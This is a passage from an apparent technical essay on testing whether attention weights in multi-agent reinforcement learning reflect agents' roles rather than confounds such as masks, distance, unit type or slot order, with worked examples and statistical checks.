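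The published attention snapshots show four agents at several moments. Agents with high random numbers concentrate their attention, while those with low numbers spread it more widely. Patil and colleagues describe the agents with high numbers as temporary leaders, but the mask alone would produce this difference in attention. The table gives the weights in a team of four if all unmasked scores were equal, with the agents in order of their random numbers.

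| Attending agent | Weight on highest | Weight on second | Weight on third | Weight on lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Lowest | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Column total | 2.08 | 1.08 | 0.58 | 0.25 |

The draw alone produces the heavy first column, which an observer could mistake for a sign of a leader. In the XOR game, the draw determines which agent takes which action, but a different agent may have the highest number at the next step, so the assignment is too brief to count as a role. Averaged over many steps, each agent gives 0.52 of its attention to itself and 0.16 to each teammate. A researcher can test for this cause by holding the observations fixed, redrawing the numbers and checking whether the attention matrix changes.

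In a food-gathering task, the version without the mask did about as well as the full system. Patil and colleagues attribute this to the food reappearing in random places, which gives the agents different observations. Where an environment separates agents in this way, the differences in what they observe can also shape the attention weights.

### Distance and visibility

An attention layer may give more weight to nearby teammates. In this invented example, it gives near teammates an average weight of 0.30 and far ones 0.10, regardless of role. Agents with the same role are near each other 80% of the time, and agents with different roles 20% of the time.

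| Pairs of agents | Weight when near | Weight when far | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same role | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Different roles | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Same-role pairs have almost twice the average attention weight of different-role pairs, but the difference disappears among pairs at the same distance. To test for this, researchers can record a distance matrix at each step and compare same-role with different-role pairs that are about equally far apart.

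Moving the agents is a stronger test. In a simulator, the researcher can save one moment of an episode, swap the positions of two agents with different jobs, update every agent's observations and run the network once. No time has passed, so the agents have not yet taken up new tasks. If the heavy weights stay with the locations instead of moving with the agents, distance is probably the cause.

Letting the episode continue tests whether the job itself depends on location, which is a separate question. In ROMA's battle of ten Marines, roles at the first step followed the agents' positions because the team had to form an arc quickly. A Marine moved from the edge of the arc to its centre might take on a different job.

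Limited sight removes distant teammates from a row, which raises the chance level for the within-role share. In a team of nine with three agents per role, the chance level is 0.25 for an agent that sees everyone, but 0.67 for one that sees only its two same-role partners and one other teammate. The researcher should calculate the chance level for each row from the teammates the agent can see.

*World-Task Factorization for Robot Learning* (Sebastián, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2026) separates world factors, such as sensing and geometry, from task factors, such as goals and role choices. World factors stay the same when the task changes, so a researcher could run another test by training a second team on the same map with a different task. Blocks that reappear in the second team's attention weights probably come from who can see or reach whom.

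### Unit type

In mixed teams, unit type may coincide almost completely with role. Wang and colleagues trained ROMA on a StarCraft map with one Medivac, two Marauders and seven Marines. ROMA's learned measure of how differently two agents behave, scaled from 0 to 1, averaged about 0.96 for agents of different types and 0.08 for agents of the same type. The system learned this measure together with the roles, so it isn't an independent check, but it shows how closely type and role can match. In such a team, blocks in the attention weights would fit types and roles equally well.

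Comparing agents of the same type that do different jobs can help separate the effect of role from that of unit type. On another map, ROMA learned to sacrifice two of its Zealots by sending them forward one at a time to set off the enemy's Banelings, which explode, while the other agents stayed back. In a policy with attention between agents, a researcher could check whether the row and column of attention weights for a sacrificed Zealot differed from those for the other Zealots. The sacrificed Zealot would also be further from its teammates, so the comparison would have to account for distance.

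The most direct test is to swap the agents' unit types. Editing the type in a saved observation is quick, but it can create an agent with a Medivac's features and a Marine's history, a combination that never occurred in training. Starting new episodes with randomly assigned types, as SMACv2 does, avoids this problem and separates type from slot number and starting position. It can't fully separate type from role, because a Marine can't heal no matter what its teammates do.

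### Agent IDs and token order

In *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough*, the transformer adds two learned vectors to each agent's token, one for its ID and one for its place in the list. Both belong to the slot, so an agent that moves to another slot gets different vectors. If $e_i$ is the sum of the two, the attention score is proportional to

$$(x_i + e_i)^\top B (x_j + e_j) = x_i^\top B x_j + x_i^\top B e_j + e_i^\top B x_j + e_i^\top B e_j$$

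The last term depends only on the slots, so training could produce a strong link between slots 1 and 2 that persists whatever the agents in those slots observe.

To test for this, the researcher puts the agents in a different order and recomputes the matrix. If $\alpha(X)$ is the attention matrix for input $X$, a layer that ignores slots satisfies

$$\alpha(PX) = P\,\alpha(X)\,P^\top$$

for every reordering $P$, which means that the weights move with the agents. If the block stays in slots 1 and 2 after other agents have moved there, IDs or token order are the cause.

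The study ran this kind of test on actions in a task where three agents had to spread out over three landmarks. With ID and position vectors, a random reordering changed 49.8% of greedy (highest-probability) actions, averaged over three training runs. This can be compared with a rough calculation that is not in the paper. A random reordering leaves a third of agents in the same slot on average, and the published diversity figures imply that two agents chose different actions about 59% of the time. If slots alone had determined the actions, reordering would have changed about $\frac{2}{3} \times 59\% = 39\%$ of them, so the measured effect is at least as large as slots alone would produce.

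A training penalty for outputs that change with the order cut the figure to 19.6%, but the share of steps on which all three agents chose the same action rose from 18.7% to 73.9%. Agents that all act alike pass a reordering test automatically, so acting alike was an easy way to satisfy the penalty. It wasn't the only way, because an order-independent policy can still give agents different jobs when their observations differ.

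With four agents, a penalty of the same strength made every agent choose the same action at every step. Reordering then changed nothing, and this policy's return of −28.0 was the highest of the six compared. The comparison used a single training run, but it shows that neither a good return nor a perfect reordering score guarantees division of labour.

The study reports only actions and returns, so its results don't show that reordering changed the attention weights. Slot information could have reached the actions through the residual connections. But the results do show that slot information can strongly affect what agents do, which is a good reason to run the reordering test on the weights too. Uniform attention would pass that test, just as identical actions did, so researchers should report the attention entropy alongside the result.

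A role can be real even if it is sensitive to order. An agent that always heals because it occupies slot 3 does have a role, but it would be wrong to attribute that role, or the attention pattern that goes with it, to the agent's situation.

### Groups that the design builds in

Some systems create the blocks directly. Gao, Liang and colleagues, in *GRDC*, describe one that infers roles and then allows messages only between agents with the same role. It works in four steps:

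1. A network encodes each agent's past observations and actions.
2. An attention layer collects information from the teammates within sight.
3. The agent compares the result with a set of learned role vectors, called prototypes, and selects one.
4. A second attention layer weighs messages from teammates that selected the same prototype.

The mask in the second attention layer makes the within-role share 1 whenever an agent has a partner in its role, and the chance level under this mask is also 1. An untrained copy of the network would show the same blocks, so they are not evidence that the network learned the roles through attention.

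The first attention layer could be more informative, since it covers all visible teammates. But GRDC gave the same role to neighbouring agents that occupied nearby landmarks, and to predators in the same area that often chased the same prey. The distance between agents could therefore explain both their roles and the attention weights.

GRDC's behavioural evidence has a similar problem. In a ten-against-ten battle, agents with the same role tended to attack the same enemies. Agents 7, 8 and 9, for instance, mainly chose enemies 3, 4 and 5. Gao and colleagues conclude that cooperation produces similar actions, but agents that stand together might also choose the same targets because they have the same enemies in range.

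Removing messages between agents in the same role lowered performance by 29.3% in the predator task. This shows that the messages help, but a fairer test of the roles would instead allow messages within random groups of the same size, or among nearest neighbours.

TAAC, the soccer system in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies*, instead discourages agents from being alike. Its "conformity loss" penalises the average cosine similarity between agents' attention outputs until the average falls to a set floor. The penalty applies to outputs, not weights, but two agents with identical rows of weights always have identical outputs. The next table shows the average similarity in a team of four if the agents' value vectors have equal length and are at right angles to one another.

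| Attention pattern | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Uniform mixing, including self-attention | 1.00 |
| All agents attend only to agent 1 | 1.00 |
| Two blocks (0.5 to itself, 0.5 to its partner) | 0.33 |
| Each agent attends only to a different agent | 0.00 |

Training with this penalty favours distinct rows whether or not the task requires them. TAAC's actor also has no residual connection, and its agents share all the layers after attention, so two agents with identical rows would have identical action probabilities. The earlier example of agents doing different jobs with uniform attention is therefore impossible in TAAC, because it required a separate path for each agent's own weapon range.

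Agents in the soccer game also earn reward for keeping their distance, and the study doesn't compare TAAC with a version that lacks the conformity loss. Teams trained with ordinary PPO, whose agents choose their actions independently, often kept a dedicated goalkeeper, the clearest individual job in the study's videos. TAAC's players kept an attacking formation and fell back when necessary.

Other training terms can also shape the attention matrix. The entropy penalty concentrates attention, and ACORM's contrastive loss makes agents in the same group more alike. The basic test is to retrain without the term and see whether the pattern remains. If the term uses groups, the researcher can also train with random groups. If the resulting blocks are equally clear, the term alone can explain their clarity.

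### Roles from behaviour alone

All these tests require evidence of the agents' jobs that doesn't come from attention. Two role-learning systems offer useful definitions of a role. One of them, ROMA, uses training that ties each role to longer-run behaviour and pushes any two agents either to have similar roles or to behave differently.

Goel, Omama and colleagues (2025), in *R3DM*, add that a role should affect what the agent does next. They give the example of two drones and two burning buildings. If the drones have similar observations so far, a system that infers roles from the past gives them the same role, and both fly to the same fire. R3DM uses extra rewards to increase

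$$I(\tau_i^{t+1:t+k};\, z_i^t)$$

which is the mutual information between the agent's current role representation $z_i^t$ and its next $k$ steps. It measures how much knowing the role reduces uncertainty about the agent's future.

In a StarCraft battle, ACORM and R3DM both had well-separated role representations at the first step. By step 20, ACORM's agents were all attacking together. Under R3DM, one Stalker had lured three enemy Zealots away while the rest of the team split into two groups. This is a single example that Goel and colleagues selected, but it shows that distinct clusters inside a network don't guarantee distinct jobs. Goel and colleagues also varied the number of roles from two to eight and found no statistically distinguishable difference in final performance, so a good win rate doesn't show how many roles a team has.

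To check whether attention weights reflect roles, a researcher can record what each agent accomplished, such as healing done, damage dealt and targets attacked, and then cluster the agents by these records or by their whole trajectories. The records should leave out position and unit type, because both could also produce the attention pattern and would influence the behavioural groups.

Even a sensible behavioural measure can mislead. The soccer study used the number of times the ball moved between teammates as a measure of passing. The team trained with Iqbal and Sha's algorithm had a very high count, but videos showed its players crowding around the ball.

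Action diversity, the number of different actions at a step divided by the number of agents, is also a limited measure of roles. Three collectors that walk in different directions score 1 although they have the same job, and three agents that all shoot score 1/3 even if one is there to draw fire.

A specialisation index uses tasks instead of individual actions. One common form compares the overall mix of tasks $T$ with the mix for each agent $A$:

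$$\text{index} = 1 - \frac{H(T \mid A)}{H(T)}$$

Here $H(T)$ is the entropy of the whole team's task mix, and $H(T \mid A)$ is the average entropy of each agent's own mix. If two agents spend 90% of their time shooting and 10% healing, and two others do the reverse, the index is 0.53. It would be 1 if each agent did only one task, and 0 if all four had the same mix. Agents that exchange jobs halfway through an episode can also score 0 over the whole episode, so the researcher should calculate the index separately for each phase.

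System Neural Diversity, which Bettini, Shankar and Prorok proposed in 2023, compares the policies themselves. It gives every agent's policy the same observations and averages the distance between the resulting action distributions over all pairs:

$$\text{SND} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathbb{E}_o\big[W(\pi_i(\cdot \mid o),\, \pi_j(\cdot \mid o))\big]$$

$W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If all agents share one network without IDs, System Neural Diversity is zero by definition, even when one agent heals and another shoots. If a team has a high specialisation index but zero System Neural Diversity, its agents have the same policy and divide the work because they are in different situations.

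### Exchanging two agents mid-episode

Swapping two agents partway through an episode helps show what keeps them in their jobs. Suppose two agents are both Marines, but one draws fire while the other shoots from behind. The researcher swaps one thing between them at a time and lets the battle continue.

| What the researcher exchanges | What it suggests if the jobs change hands |
|---|---|
| Positions | The jobs depend on location |
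| Health | The jobs depend on the units' condition |
| Internal memories | The jobs depend on what each agent has experienced |
| Slots in the agent list | The jobs depend on IDs or token order |
| Separate networks or adapters | The jobs depend on each agent's learned parameters |

The researcher then compares the attention weights with the jobs after each exchange. If the pattern moves when, and only when, the jobs move, it probably reflects the jobs. If exchanging positions moves the pattern but leaves the jobs unchanged, location is a better explanation. Some exchanges produce inputs the network has never received, such as when an agent at the back has a memory of the front line. Exchanging two agents with the same job is a useful control, because it disrupts the network in a similar way without changing who does what.

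### Comparing the groups on held-out episodes

If a team's jobs are stable, the researcher can group the agents by behaviour in one set of episodes and by attention in another. The adjusted Rand index then measures how well the two groupings agree. It counts the pairs of agents that are together in both groupings and corrects for chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random grouping would give on average.

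Suppose behaviour divides six agents into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, while attention divides them into {1, 2, 4} and {3, 5, 6}. Four of the six agents seem to be in the right group. But each grouping puts 6 of the 15 possible pairs together, and they share only two of these, {1, 2} and {5, 6}. Chance alone would give $6 \times 6/15 = 2.4$ shared pairs, so the index is

$$\frac{2 - 2.4}{6 - 2.4} = -0.11$$

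The agreement is slightly worse than chance. Any way of dividing six agents into two triples places at least four of them correctly, so the number of correctly placed agents is a poor measure for small teams.

The researcher should also calculate the index between the attention groups and groups based on distance, on unit type and on slot. If the attention groups agree with the distance groups at 0.9 and with the behavioural groups at 0.5, distance is the better explanation.

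If agents change jobs between episodes, the researcher can take the attention groups from the early part of each episode and the behavioural groups from the later part. This also applies Goel and colleagues' idea that a role should help predict the future.

Grouping discards the size of the weights. To keep it, the researcher can fit a model of the logarithm of each weight:

$$\ln \alpha_{ij} = c_i + \beta_1 d_{ij} + \beta_2 T_{ij} + \beta_3 R_{ij}$$

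Here $d_{ij}$ is distance, $T_{ij}$ is 1 if the agents have the same unit type, and $R_{ij}$ is 1 if their behaviour puts them in the same role. The constant $c_i$, fitted separately for each row at each time step, absorbs the softmax's normalisation. Masked weights must be excluded because the logarithm of zero is undefined. For teams whose roles depend on each other, a separate coefficient for each pair of roles can replace the single role term, so that the model also detects patterns such as medics attending to gunners.

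The researcher fits the model with and without the role term on one set of episodes, then compares the errors on held-out episodes. If the role term doesn't reduce the error, distance and type explain the weights just as well without it. If every medic is also a Medivac at the back of the formation, more episodes won't separate the effects of role, type and distance. The researcher then has to move or exchange agents to separate them.
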